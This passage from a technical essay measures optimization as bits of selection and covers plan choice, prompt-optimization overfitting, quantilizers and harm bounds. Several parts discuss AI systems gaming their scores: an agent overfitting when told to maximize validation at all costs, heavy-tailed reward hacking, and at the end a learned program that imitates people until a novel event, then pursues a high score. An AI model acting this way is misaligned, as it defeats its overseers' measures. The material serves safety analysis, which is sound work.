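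Training also changes the base distribution. Ren and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter prover solves 58.6% of miniF2F with a single sample, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro solved with 16,384. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports 93.03% with 2,048 complete proofs and no splitting, slightly better than the older Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with four times as many. The number of bits splitting seems to save therefore depends on which prover the whole-task figure comes from.

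Several other results don't allow even a rough conversion. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) reports a pass rate of 90.4% without splitting and a significant improvement with it, but doesn't give the size of the improvement. The system in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) splits a theorem only after a direct proof has failed, so it makes direct and split attempts on different sets of problems. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, but measures its budget in hours. *MechMath* (2026) solved 242 of the 244 miniF2F problems, but the systems it is compared with used from 32 to 25,600 samples.

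A clean conversion to bits would need one model, one fixed plan and independent draws. The experimenter would count the draws each lemma takes in its own prompt, and the draws it takes when the model writes it as the next part of the complete proof. Beirami and colleagues' estimator turns both sets of counts into bits, and the difference between the two totals is what the fresh prompts contribute. Comparing the total for lemmas written within the complete proof with the bits for complete proofs by any route would show how much the plan had narrowed the target.

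## Choosing the plan: the bits a subtask tally leaves out

Someone has to choose a plan before a developer can test subtasks, and choosing a good one is a form of selection. A developer might try 32 ways of dividing a program, keep the one with the best results, and report only the bits that its five parts needed. The total would then leave out the bits used to select the plan. These *uncounted bits* can be anywhere from zero to more than the entire tally.

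### Counting the plan and the output together

Treat the plan z as one more thing that the process produces. Before selection, plan z comes up with probability Q(z) and leads to output y with probability Q(y|z). Selection changes these to P(z) and P(y|z). The chain rule then works as it did for a two-part program:

$$D\big(P(z,y)\|Q(z,y)\big)=D\big(P(z)\|Q(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{P(z)}\left[D\big(P(y|z)\|Q(y|z)\big)\right]$$

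The first term is the number of bits used to choose the plan. The second is the average number used within the plan, which is what a subtask tally counts.

Users receive the finished program and usually never see the plan. To count bits for the program alone, apply the chain rule in the other order:

$$D\big(P(z,y)\|Q(z,y)\big)=D\big(P(y)\|Q(y)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{P(y)}\left[D\big(P(z|y)\|Q(z|y)\big)\right]$$

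Here Q(y) is the output distribution averaged over unselected plans. The last term is never negative, so the divergence of the outputs is at most the total for plan and output together. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, the rule that dropping a variable, or processing both distributions in the same way, can't increase the divergence between them.

The gap depends on how well the plan can be identified from the finished program. If each plan leads to a recognizably different kind of program, as with the 16 routes, the last term is zero and every bit used to choose the plan also counts for the outputs. If all plans lead to the same mix of programs, choosing among them doesn't affect the outputs. Most cases lie in between. Suppose plans A and B are equally likely, A leads to a program with a database 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the programs are otherwise alike.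 Always choosing A takes 1 bit, but it raises the share of programs with a database only from 50% to 80%, which is 0.28 bits of selection on the outputs.

In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) work out the same gap for models that start from a blank text and fill in several words at a time. The order in which the words are filled in corresponds to the plan. They prove that the divergence for the text alone is smaller than the divergence for text and order together, by an amount they call the "credit for mixing paths". In one of their examples, an otherwise perfect model takes two rounds to fill in two binary digits that should agree 70% of the time. The divergence of the correct distribution from the model's is 0.059 bits for the digits and order together, and 0.031 bits for the digits alone.

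### What different ways of choosing cost

A developer who uses one standard plan whatever the results spends no bits on it, because P(z) and Q(z) are the same. The same is true of a developer who asks a model for a plan, takes the first one and sticks to it. (This counts from a base that already includes the plan. Counted from unplanned attempts at the whole task, a fixed route can still add bits by narrowing the target.)

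Suppose the developer draws 32 plans, turns each into a finished program, and keeps the program with the best test result. The subtask tally for each plan is 12 bits. The chance that the search returns a particular plan can't exceed the average number of times that plan appears among 32 draws, which is 32 × Q(z). Its density ratio is therefore at most 32, so the choice adds at most 5 bits, for a total of up to 17. The same reasoning covers the plan and its program as a pair, so the bound holds whether the winner had a better plan or just a luckier run. If the rule is simply to keep the top score, the best-of-n formula lowers the limit to 3.6 bits for the choice and 15.6 in total.

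The developer might then reuse the winning plan on 100 new tasks. The outputs of any one task can be up to 17 bits from the base, but the choice of plan counts only once across all 100, so the joint total is at most 1,205 bits instead of 1,700.

Choosing the plan along the way can add many more bits. If the developer compares eight ways to continue before each of the five parts and keeps the best, each choice adds at most 3 bits and all five add at most 15, although the developer looks at only 40 alternatives. Choosing once among 40 complete plans would add at most 5.3 bits.

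An experienced programmer may write down a good plan without comparing alternatives. If the model would have produced that plan 1 time in 1,000, using it every time makes it 1,000 times as likely, which takes about 10 bits of selection. In general, even if the programmer discards no alternatives, choosing a plan z by foresight takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/Q(z)) bits, where Q(z) is the model's probability of producing z.

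| How the developer chooses the plan | Bits on the plan, at most | Total with a tally of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard plan, or the first one drawn | 0 | 12 |
| Best of 32 plans | 5 | 17 |
| Foresight, plan with probability 1/1,000 | 10 | 22 |
| Best of 8 continuations at each of five steps | 15 | 27 |

The foresight figure depends on what counts as the same plan. A model might produce the exact wording of a 300-token plan with probability 2<sup>−300</sup>, so selecting that wording would take 300 bits. Nearly all of those bits concern phrasing. If phrasing doesn't affect the programs, the developer can group plans that set the same subtasks and count only the bits needed to choose the group. By the data-processing inequality, this still gives a ceiling for the outputs, and the ceiling is much lower.

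### Plans with short descriptions

Even without knowing how a planner thinks, we can put an upper bound on the bits of selection its foresight adds. Suppose the planner can influence the rest of the system only by sending the number of one of 32 prepared plans. That message has 5 bits. Random choice would pick any given plan 1 time in 32, so no planner, however clever, can make a plan more than 32 times as likely as random choice would.

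The same idea extends to open-ended plans. Take a language in which strings of bits encode plans and no complete code is the beginning of another. Tossing a coin for each bit then gives a base distribution, in which a plan with an n-bit code has a probability of at least 2<sup>−n</sup>. An optimizer that finds the best plan with an n-bit code turns out to be about as strong as a rule that picks at random from the top 2<sup>−n</sup> of the base distribution:

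1. The optimizer's plan has a probability of at least 2<sup>−n</sup> by itself. The plans that score at least as well, including this one, therefore fill the top 2<sup>−n</sup> of the distribution, and the random rule does at least as well as the optimizer.
2. In the other direction, let a pseudo-random generator produce a long list of plans from the base distribution. About 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> belongs to the top 2<sup>−n</sup>, so one should appear within the first few multiples of 2<sup>n</sup> entries. Writing down its position takes about n bits, and the instruction to run the generator and take that entry takes a fixed number c more. An optimizer with n + c bits can therefore name a plan from the top 2<sup>−n</sup>.

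The constant c depends on the language and might be hundreds of bits, so this equivalence means little for a 5-bit choice and more for one of thousands of bits. A short code can also have large effects, for instance by starting a powerful search on another computer. The bound limits how far the planner moves the choice from coin tossing, but no one has reason to trust coin tossing as a baseline.

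### Which distribution over plans?

An obvious objection is that no base distribution over plans is uniquely correct. If the 32 plans are equally likely, always using the best one takes 5 bits of selection. Someone could instead argue that any competent programmer would have chosen it half the time, in which case it takes 1 bit.

The objection is weakest when a model writes the plans. A standard planning prompt then defines Q(z) as clearly as the original prompt defines the base distribution for outputs, and a developer can sample plans to estimate how often each kind comes up. There is no comparable way to define or estimate Q(z) for a plan that one person wrote for one task.

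The choice of Q(z) may matter less than it seems to. If everyone agrees on a base distribution for finished programs, such as the distribution of the model's complete attempts, the selected programs have a definite divergence from it that doesn't depend on plans. Any Q(z) that gives back the agreed base when averaged over plans provides a valid upper bound on that divergence, so the choice among them affects only how tight the bound is. If two versions of Q(z) never differ by more than a factor of 4 on any plan, the bits counted for choosing the plan differ by at most 2.

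This answer fails when the developer also replaces the base with a new one built from plans and subtask prompts. Choosing Q(z) then means choosing what counts as unselected, so the objection applies in full.

### The search for a search

This choice can matter a great deal, as a dispute about evolution shows. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask whether finding a good search method is any easier than the original search. They compare a blind search that succeeds with probability p to an assisted one that succeeds with probability q, and call log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) the *active information* of the assisted search. In their example the target is the bottom right square of a 4 × 4 grid, so a blind search succeeds 1 time in 16. A searcher who is equally likely to pick from the rightmost four squares or from the bottom twelve succeeds 1 time in 6, a gain of 1.41 bits. If the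 target is in the bottom left corner instead, the same searcher succeeds 1 time in 24, a loss of about 0.58 bits.

Dembski, Ewert and Marks later proved that at most a fraction p/q of all searches succeed with probability q or more. This is because searches succeed with probability p on average, and if more than p/q of them reached q, the average would be higher than p. So picking searches at random until one is good enough takes at least log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) bits, which is as many as the good search saves. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves a similar result for machine learning, where at most a fraction 2<sup>−b</sup> of strategies save b bits or more.

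The theorem matches the accounting for plans. In the earlier example, splitting a task into two subtasks with fresh prompts raised the success rate from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 16. If unselected plans succeed 1 time in 1,024 on average, at most 1 plan in 64 can succeed at least 1 time in 16. Choosing such a plan therefore takes at least 6 bits, the same 6 bits that the prompts supplied.

Dembski and Marks reach a much larger figure by treating every possible probability distribution over outputs as an equally likely search. They prove that the number of bits needed to find a good search then grows exponentially with the active information, which is the number of bits that search saves. With 1,024 possible outputs, only one of them correct, about 1 in 2<sup>95</sup> of these distributions gives the correct output a chance of 1/16 or more. Finding such a distribution therefore takes about 95 bits,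 and using it saves 6 bits in the original search.

Dembski has used such results to argue that evolution needs a designer. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, reply that most searches in the uniform distribution are absurd, since they ignore fitness or even prefer less fit organisms. They imagine an organism with 1,000 DNA bases that starts with a random sequence, compares the 3,000 sequences that differ from it in one base, and moves to the fittest of them if that is fitter than its current one. A single step makes it about 3,001 times as likely to reach the fittest possible sequence, which is 11.6 bits of active information. In simulations where every sequence had a random fitness, the worst kind of landscape for climbing, the organism still typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. In nature, similar sequences tend to have similar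 fitness, which makes climbing far more effective.

A follow-up post, *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015), makes clear that the critics accept the theorems and dispute only what follows from them. One inference in the original paper does not follow from its theorem. Dembski and Marks prove that active information, averaged over all possible targets, is never positive, and they conclude that any non-uniform search does worse on average than a blind one. *On a Remark by Robert J. Marks and William A. Dembski* (2012) objects that all searches should do equally well on average, and they do if one averages success rates. Someone who looks for a coin in the first of two boxes 75% of the time finds it half the time, averaged over the two possible locations, just as a blind searcher does. Active information is the logarithm of the success rate relative to blind search, and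 only its average falls, to −0.21 bits.

The dispute supports counting the choice of plan as selection, because a plan that raises the success rate above the average over plans must be unusual among plans. It doesn't support assuming a uniform distribution over plans. Plans written by people and models draw on experience of what works, so under a base distribution that reflects this, choosing the plan will take far fewer than 95 bits.

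### Changing course can save bits

A developer who revises the plan in response to results can use fewer bits in total by dropping a plan that isn't working, even though the ceilings above grow with every choice.

Take the earlier two-design example, where step two is much harder after design Y than after design X, and let the developer draw a new design after a set number of failures at step two:

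| Failures before drawing a new design | Bits on the design | Bits on step two | Total | Average step draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.24 | 1.91 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 1.45 | 1.94 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 2.28 | 12.0 |
| Never | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 18 |

Giving up sooner adds bits to the design choice, because Y rarely survives, but it removes more from step two. The developer who gives up after four failures uses only 0.03 bits more than the minimum for guaranteed success, and needs slightly fewer draws than one who restarts after every failure. Counting only step two would still be wrong, giving 1.45 bits instead of 1.94.

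Models that fill in several words at once provide a loose parallel. If the correct answer is "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, a model that draws both words independently will sometimes write "New Angeles". The divergence of the correct distribution from the model's is then 1 bit. A model that chooses the second word based on the first can avoid the error. Carballo-Castro, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* how much splitting one such step into two reduces this divergence. Each word left to the second step reduces it by the number of bits that the first step's words reveal about that word on average, and the total reduction is the sum over those words.

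### Reusing the same tests

Developers who compare plans usually score them repeatedly on the same tests and base each new plan on the earlier scores. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*. The winning plan may then suit those tests rather than the task. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives bounds that add up over steps much as bits of selection do.

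Their simplest bound comes from counting the possible histories of what the developer has learned from the tests so far. Suppose any plan fixed before seeing the tests has at most a one-in-a-million chance of a badly misleading score. If k bits are enough to record the history, there are at most 2<sup>k</sup> histories, each leading to one next plan. The chance that the next plan has a badly misleading score is then at most 2<sup>k</sup> in a million, or about 1 in 1,000 when k = 10.

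The more general version uses *max-information*, the smallest k such that no result makes any dataset more than 2<sup>k</sup> times as likely as it was before. It is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. If one step has max-information of at most k<sub>1</sub>, and the next has at most k<sub>2</sub> whatever the first step produced, the two together have at most k<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub>, even if the second step depends on the first.

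Dwork and colleagues also point out that an average isn't enough for this purpose. Ten bits of max-information can raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most about 0.1%, while 10 bits of mutual information, which is an average, can raise it to 25%.

Max-information compares the plan that a search chose on these tests with the plans it would have chosen on other tests of the same kind. This is different from the number of bits used to select the plan. A search that returned the same excellent plan for every set of tests would have zero max-information, so its scores would be accurate. But if that plan were very rare among the model's first drafts, using it would still take many bits of selection.

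### An automated search for better instructions

Software now does much of this searching. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model receives its current instruction and four mistakes, then writes four new versions, for a total of up to 80 rewrites. The loop scores the new versions on a fixed set of test items and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the final instructions on 600 items that the loop never used.

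Each round keeps either the current instruction or one of four rewrites. Compared with picking among these five at random, the loop can make any choice at most five times as likely, which is 2.3 bits per round and at most 46 bits over 20 rounds. Treating the starting instruction and the 80 rewrites as a list prepared beforehand would give only 6.3 bits, but would leave out the fact that each round builds on the winner of the last. The true figure is probably well below 46 bits, since most rewrites after the first round made the instruction worse. If a loop accepted just three rewrites, about 16 bits would be enough to record which ones.

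In a pre-registered study with two small Qwen2.5 models, the final score on the loop's own test items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The ceiling in bits was the same in both cases, but luck could raise a score more easily with fewer items.

A bound in an appendix to Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *VERSE*, shows how the bits and the number of items combine. If the final choice can take at most N values once all the other randomness is fixed, then its score on m items exceeds its true accuracy on average by at most

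$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}$$

For the instruction loops, N is 5<sup>20</sup>. With 256 items the bound is 25 points, well above the gaps Hu and Tang measured. With 16 items it is 100 points, so it doesn't limit the gap.

Hu and Tang also started from instructions that were already good, this time with the newer Qwen3.5-4B. They tested their own loop and GEPA, a published optimizer that keeps a pool of candidate programs and returns the one with the best validation score. The two tasks were sorting questions into 50 types and sorting bank customers' messages into 77.

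| Search and task | Test items | Gain on those items (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop, questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, bank messages | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop, bank messages | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, questions | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, questions | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

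With 16 items, most of the reported improvement was luck. Each result comes from only four or five runs, so the small held-out differences mean little, but the gaps between reported and real gains are large.

A smaller test set also lets GEPA try more candidates for the same effort. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, it built a pool of 91 programs when the set had 16 items and 9 when it had 256, but the held-out gains on the question task were similar, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. Choosing the best of 91 programs prepared in advance would add at most 6.5 bits. But GEPA also uses validation scores to build the pool, and the 6.5 bits don't count that selection. GEPA's large gaps were 1.1 to 1.9 times as big as Hu and Tang predicted with a model based on a single choice from the pool. *RA-MoWE* (2026) likewise warns that, for its own search over workflows, a guarantee based on the number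 of candidates holds only if the developer fixes the candidates before looking at the validation results.

Wang and colleagues' own search looks for a better *harness*, the prompts, tools and workflow around a model. It keeps one of three candidates in each of six rounds, then uses 50 validation tasks to pick among the six winners and the original harness. These choices add at most 12.3 bits. The best harness solved 42.3% of new software tasks, compared with 39.2% for the best one from earlier methods. The 12.3 bits don't count the drafts that the optimizer tried on training tasks and changed before submitting anything. It could run up to 24 of these experiments per round.

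The amount of feedback matters too. By the same bound, six rounds of one-bit feedback on whether the score improved could inflate the final score by at most 25 points on average. Six rounds of exact scores raise the limit to 51 points. If the feedback also lists which tasks changed, as Wang and colleagues' does, the limit can exceed 100 points and become meaningless.

The extra feedback may not help. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tested AI research agents on eight datasets and found that one-bit feedback worked at least as well as full scores. Prompts of 32 tokens were enough to reproduce most of the performance the agents had reached through long searches. The agents overfitted when they were given the validation data and told to maximize the validation score at all costs. In that setup, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of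 102 checkpoints.

In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 to 0.01 percentage points, while the error on a held-out model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Picking one of 34 prepared methods takes at most 5.1 bits, but the agent had the validation models' results and could design each new method to fit them. Most of the fit may therefore have come from how the agent wrote the methods. That changes the base distribution, which a count of candidates doesn't include.

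A gain on the selection tests can also be real. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports two searches that each gained 6.0 points on their selection sets. On new tests, one gained only 0.4 points and the other gained 4.4. Comparing each selection gain with what chance would produce distinguished the two searches. The gain that mostly disappeared was below the median for chance, and the gain that mostly held was above the 95th percentile. The gap between validation and held-out reward can also vary widely between runs. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which picked its winner on 24 tasks, it ranged from 0.034 to 0.160 across repeated runs.

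Fresh test items are an easy remedy for the reporting problem. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items the loop had never used, which took a tenth of the resources the search did. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Rescoring doesn't reduce the number of bits, because the loop still returns the same instruction.

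Held-out tests can also miss a problem if they share a flaw with the tests used for selection. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found the same quirk in the answer options of the search, validation and test questions in a set of mathematics questions. A harness that exploits the quirk scores well on all three, so the gap between validation and held-out scores stays small even if the search has selected for exploiting the quirk instead of for better mathematics.

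## What the total says about the risk of harm

A developer can turn a total in bits into a limit on harm, but the limit depends on whether the harm comes from a single step or from several steps together. For the five-part program, whose parts each pass 1 time in 8, the same 15 bits of selection can allow harm in up to 1 program in 25,000 if it comes from a single step, or up to 1 in 6 if it comes from several steps together.

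### The quantilizer's guarantee

The basic limit comes from work on *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, keeping those outputs in their original proportions. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives an example of a base distribution in which actions that people would take more often have higher probability.

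A quantilizer with q = 1/8 applies the same selection as a test that 1 output in 8 passes. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so if h(y) is the harm that output y does, and is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h]=\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)\le\sum_y\frac{Q(y)}{q}\,h(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[h]}{q}$$

Picking from the top 10% of outputs therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or how badly the score is wrong, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of, as long as they are rare in the base distribution.

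Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee gets a higher average score. If a rule makes some output t times as likely, all the harm might lie in that output, and expected harm would then rise by a factor of t. A rule that guarantees a factor of at most t must therefore keep every density ratio at or below t. Under that cap, a rule gets the highest average score by moving as much probability as possible onto the highest-scoring outputs, which is what a quantilizer does.

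This explains why a quantilizer picks at random. A forum question, *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asks why a system shouldn't just take the action at the 99th percentile. If that action is a program the model writes with probability 2<sup>−300</sup>, always choosing it makes it 2<sup>300</sup> times as likely, and the guarantee is useless. The same question proposes sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. That leaves 9% of the distribution, so the limit is a factor of 11.1, compared with 10 for the whole top 10%. One answer points out that cutting off the top can still help if the score becomes unreliable quickly enough near the top.

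The guarantee fails if a developer lets hidden benefits cancel hidden harms when averaging. Suppose that, before selection, half of the outputs do one unit of harm and the other half do one unit of good, and the score misses both effects. The average harm is zero, so doubling it for one bit of selection still gives a bound of zero. But if that selection keeps only the harmful half, every output does one unit of harm. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitating the base distribution keeps any guarantee.

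Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores: driving a car out of a valley, controlling a hopping robot and playing video pinball. On all three, systems trained to maximize the score did badly at the real goal, and quantilizers trained to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only to pinball, and even there a trained imitator only approximates the distribution in the proof.

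### The average ratio and the largest one

The quantilizer's limit uses the *largest* density ratio, while bits of selection average the logarithm of the ratio. For a single pass/fail test, both give the same limit because every surviving output has the same ratio. They differ for best-of-8, which takes at most 1.74 bits. Raising 2 to that power would give a limit of 3.3 times the base rate, but the correct limit is 8 times, because the top output can become almost 8 times as likely.

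Stepwise selection can also raise the risk of harm by more than the average total implies. In the two-design example, the developer who commits to the first design uses 3 bits of selection on average, but makes passing programs with design Y 32 times as likely, which is 5 bits. Suppose all passing programs with design Y are harmful. They make up 1 in 64 unselected attempts and half of the finished programs. Multiplying the base rate by 2<sup>3</sup> would give at most 1 in 8.

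A limit on the average does restrict harm, but much more weakly. If harmful outputs have probability ε before selection and b afterwards, the data-processing inequality gives

$$D(P\|Q)\ge b\log_2\frac{b}{\varepsilon}+(1-b)\log_2\frac{1-b}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If ε is one in a million and the budget is 1 bit, the formula allows b to be as high as 6.8%. If the 1 bit instead capped the largest ratio, b could be at most two in a million. The limits differ because a procedure can move a little probability onto an extremely rare output without raising the average much.

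*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) applies this to language models trained on reward scores and argues that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't protect against *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. For example, suppose an output has probability 2<sup>−100</sup> and a completely false score of 2<sup>50</sup>. Producing it 1 time in 10,000 takes less than 0.01 bits, yet raises the average score by more than 100 billion. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 uses a whole bit and can at most double the average error. The paper's measurements suggest that the scores of open-source reward models are not heavy-tailed, but this doesn't settle whether their errors are, and future models may differ.

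### Three limits from the same 15 bits

If the five independent parts, each selected at 1 in 8, each contribute an expected harm of one in a million before selection, the limit on harm after selection depends on how many parts a harm can involve.

If the harm from part i depends only on part i, the density ratio for that part is 8. This would be true of a part that deletes a file when it runs, whatever the rest of the program does. Each part then adds at most eight in a million to the risk of harm, and the five parts together add at most 40 in a million.

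If the harm from part i can depend on everything up to and including part i, the relevant ratio is that of the first i parts together, which is 8<sup>i</sup>. The same line of code might be safe after one choice of data format and destructive after another. Adding up the five ratios gives

$$8+64+512+4096+32768=37{,}448$$

and the limit is about 0.037.

If the harm can be any property of the finished program, we can use only the ratio for complete programs, which is 32,768. The total harm rate before selection is five in a million, and multiplying it by that ratio gives about 0.16.

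| Harm from part i can depend on | Largest density ratios | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Part i alone | 8 for each part | 0.00004 |
| Parts 1 to i | 8 for the first part, rising to 32,768 for the fifth | 0.037 |
| The entire program | 32,768 | 0.16 |

Expected harm reaches these limits when every harmful version passes its tests, and falls below them when some fail. The average alone would give an even weaker limit than the last row, because 15 bits of KL divergence could in principle raise a rate of five in a million to 88%.

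In the middle row, one in a million is an average over the unselected model's own earlier steps, and selection may favour earlier steps after which harm is much more likely. If the developer knows instead that the harm rate at each step is at most one in a million after *every* possible set of earlier steps, each step again contributes at most eight in a million, and the limit is again 0.00004, even if the steps depend on one another. This requires knowing much more, because the rate must also hold in situations that the model would rarely reach without selection.

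In a long task, the total bits of selection can be almost useless for limiting the risk of harm from a single step. A flawless run of the million-move Towers of Hanoi took about 1,500 bits of selection, and multiplying any realistic harm rate by 2<sup>1,500</sup> gives a limit far above 100%. But the model got each move right 99.9% of the time, so a test that accepts only correct moves makes any one move at most 1.001 times as likely as before. If the harm comes from a single move, selection therefore raises its probability by at most 0.1% of the original value.

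Uncounted bits weaken all three limits. If the developer tries 32 plans and keeps the best finished program, expected harm can be up to 32 times higher. The local limit rises to 0.0013, and the limit for the entire program rises above 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

### What a limit on each step adds

Splitting the task doesn't by itself reduce any of these numbers. If the parts are independent and face the same five tests, whole-task and stepwise selection produce the same distribution, so harm is equally common under both. The local limit of 0.00004 also applies when a developer generates 32,768 complete programs and keeps the one where every part passes.

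Stepwise selection can limit how much selection falls on any one step, whereas a test of the finished program does not. Suppose 1 program in 32,768 passes a final test, and the result depends entirely on part three. The total is still 15 bits, but they all fall on that part, and harmful versions of it can become 32,768 times as likely. Even if all harm is local, the upper limit on the probability of harm is then 0.033, about 800 times higher than when the bits are spread evenly.

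To get this protection, the developer needs to cap the number of candidates for each part. If the developer chooses among at most eight, no version of a part becomes more than 8 times as likely, given the parts before it, whatever the score rewards. Retrying until a part passes has no such cap. If a part passes only 1 time in 2,048, the developer applies 11 bits of selection to it, perhaps without noticing. Giving up after eight draws and reporting failure keeps the limit, but giving up and restarting as often as necessary still applies all 11 bits.

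Local limits are also easier to check. Suppose the developer wants expected harm below 1 in 1,000. If harm can be any property of the program, the base rate has to be below about 1 in 33 million, and confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 98 million unselected programs, all harmless. If harm is local, the rate for each part has to be below 1 in 40,000, and confirming that with the same confidence takes 120,000 harmless samples of each part. Testing 98 million programs is impractical for most purposes, so a developer who wants to use the whole-program limit needs some other reason to trust the base distribution.

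### Harmless parts that are harmful together

Checking each step separately can miss a harm that arises only from a combination of steps. Suppose 1 in 16 unselected versions of each of the five parts has a certain feature. The feature does nothing by itself, but a program with the feature in all five parts is harmful. Without selection, 1 in 16<sup>5</sup> programs, or about one in a million, would be harmful in this way.

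Now suppose every version with the feature passes its part's test. Selection makes the feature 8 times as likely in each part, so half of the accepted versions have it. All five parts have it in 1 of every 32 finished programs. Someone who inspected the accepted parts one at a time would see only a common, harmless feature.

The factor of 8 applies once for each part that the harm needs. A harm that needs two particular parts can become at most 64 times as common, and one that needs three at most 512 times as common. If a developer could show that no harm in this program involves more than two parts, a total base rate of five in a million could rise to at most 320 in a million. This is hard to show because the developer would have to rule out interactions that nobody has seen.

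Testing finished programs for the combination itself fixes the problem with little extra selection. If the developer discards programs that have the feature in all five parts, 31 out of 32 survive, so the test adds 0.05 bits. The total rises from 15 bits to 15.05, and this harm falls to zero.

### Repeated choices

According to the announcement of Taylor's work, ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system faces similar choices repeatedly. One difficulty is that luck averages out over many rounds. Suppose a system plays 100 separate games, and its unselected scores in each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Picking from the top 1% of complete 100-game runs improves the total by about 27 points, while picking from the top 1% separately in every game improves it by about 267.

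If each game causes its own harm and the total is the sum, choosing among complete runs and choosing separately in each game both multiply harm by at most 100, so choosing separately gives ten times the benefit for the same limit on harm. If harm can depend on the whole run, choosing among complete runs still multiplies it by at most 100 (6.6 bits). The limit for choosing in each game rises to 100<sup>100</sup> (664 bits), because a particular run can become that many times as likely.

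Another answer to the forum question makes this objection in terms of percentiles. A chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile policy. The actions soon lead to situations that almost never occur under the base distribution, and the simple guarantee no longer applies there. According to the answer, people want the system to do something unlikely for a task such as curing cancer, so they can't also restrict it to likely plans. The minimum number of bits for guaranteed success supports this, because splitting the task can't lower it. Moderation at each step may still bring some benefit, according to the same answer, but without a guarantee.

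Between harm in a single step and harm in a complete run lies the case where harm depends on the situation the system is in. Researchers often model this as a *Markov decision process*, where a system moves between states and its next state depends only on its current state and action. Let Z<sub>Q</sub>(s) be the share of time the unselected system spends in state s, and Z<sub>P</sub>(s) the share after selection. If every state carries some unknown but fixed harm, the quantilizer's proof works with states in place of outputs:

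$$\text{expected harm after selection}\le\max_s\frac{Z_P(s)}{Z_Q(s)}\times\text{expected harm before}$$

A planner can then look for the policy with the highest reward after subtracting a multiple of this largest ratio. This takes time polynomial in the size of the problem, so it is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. As with a quantilizer, the best policy may have to choose at random.

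This limit can be much tighter than the one for complete runs. Suppose an unselected system moves to state X or state Y with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and a selected one always moves to X. The selected path is now 2<sup>100</sup> times as likely, which is 100 bits, but the expected time spent in X has only doubled. Harm that depends only on the current state can therefore at most double. But if the harm comes from never visiting Y, the state has to include the path so far, and the factor is again 2<sup>100</sup>.

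*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) avoids the build-up differently, by having its agent choose only once. The agent can stay in any state, but a few states are corrupt, meaning that they report false rewards. It picks at random among the states whose reported reward exceeds a threshold and then stays there, so a long episode takes no more selection than a short one. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.968 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose at least 3.2% of states reach it. Choosing among them makes each at most 32 times as likely, so the chance of landing in a corrupt one is at most 3.2%. Even if corrupt states have a true reward of 0, the agent's average true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or 0.94.

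### A small budget over a long episode

All of these limits multiply the harm rate of the base distribution, so an error in that rate carries through to the result. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show how this can go wrong when the base is a model trained to imitate trusted people. They consider a system that learns to raise a score while staying within a fixed KL divergence of the imitator. In their theory, the imitator is an idealized one that weighs every possible program for predicting what people do, and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

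1. Take any program that predicts people well. Another program makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to pursuing a high score.
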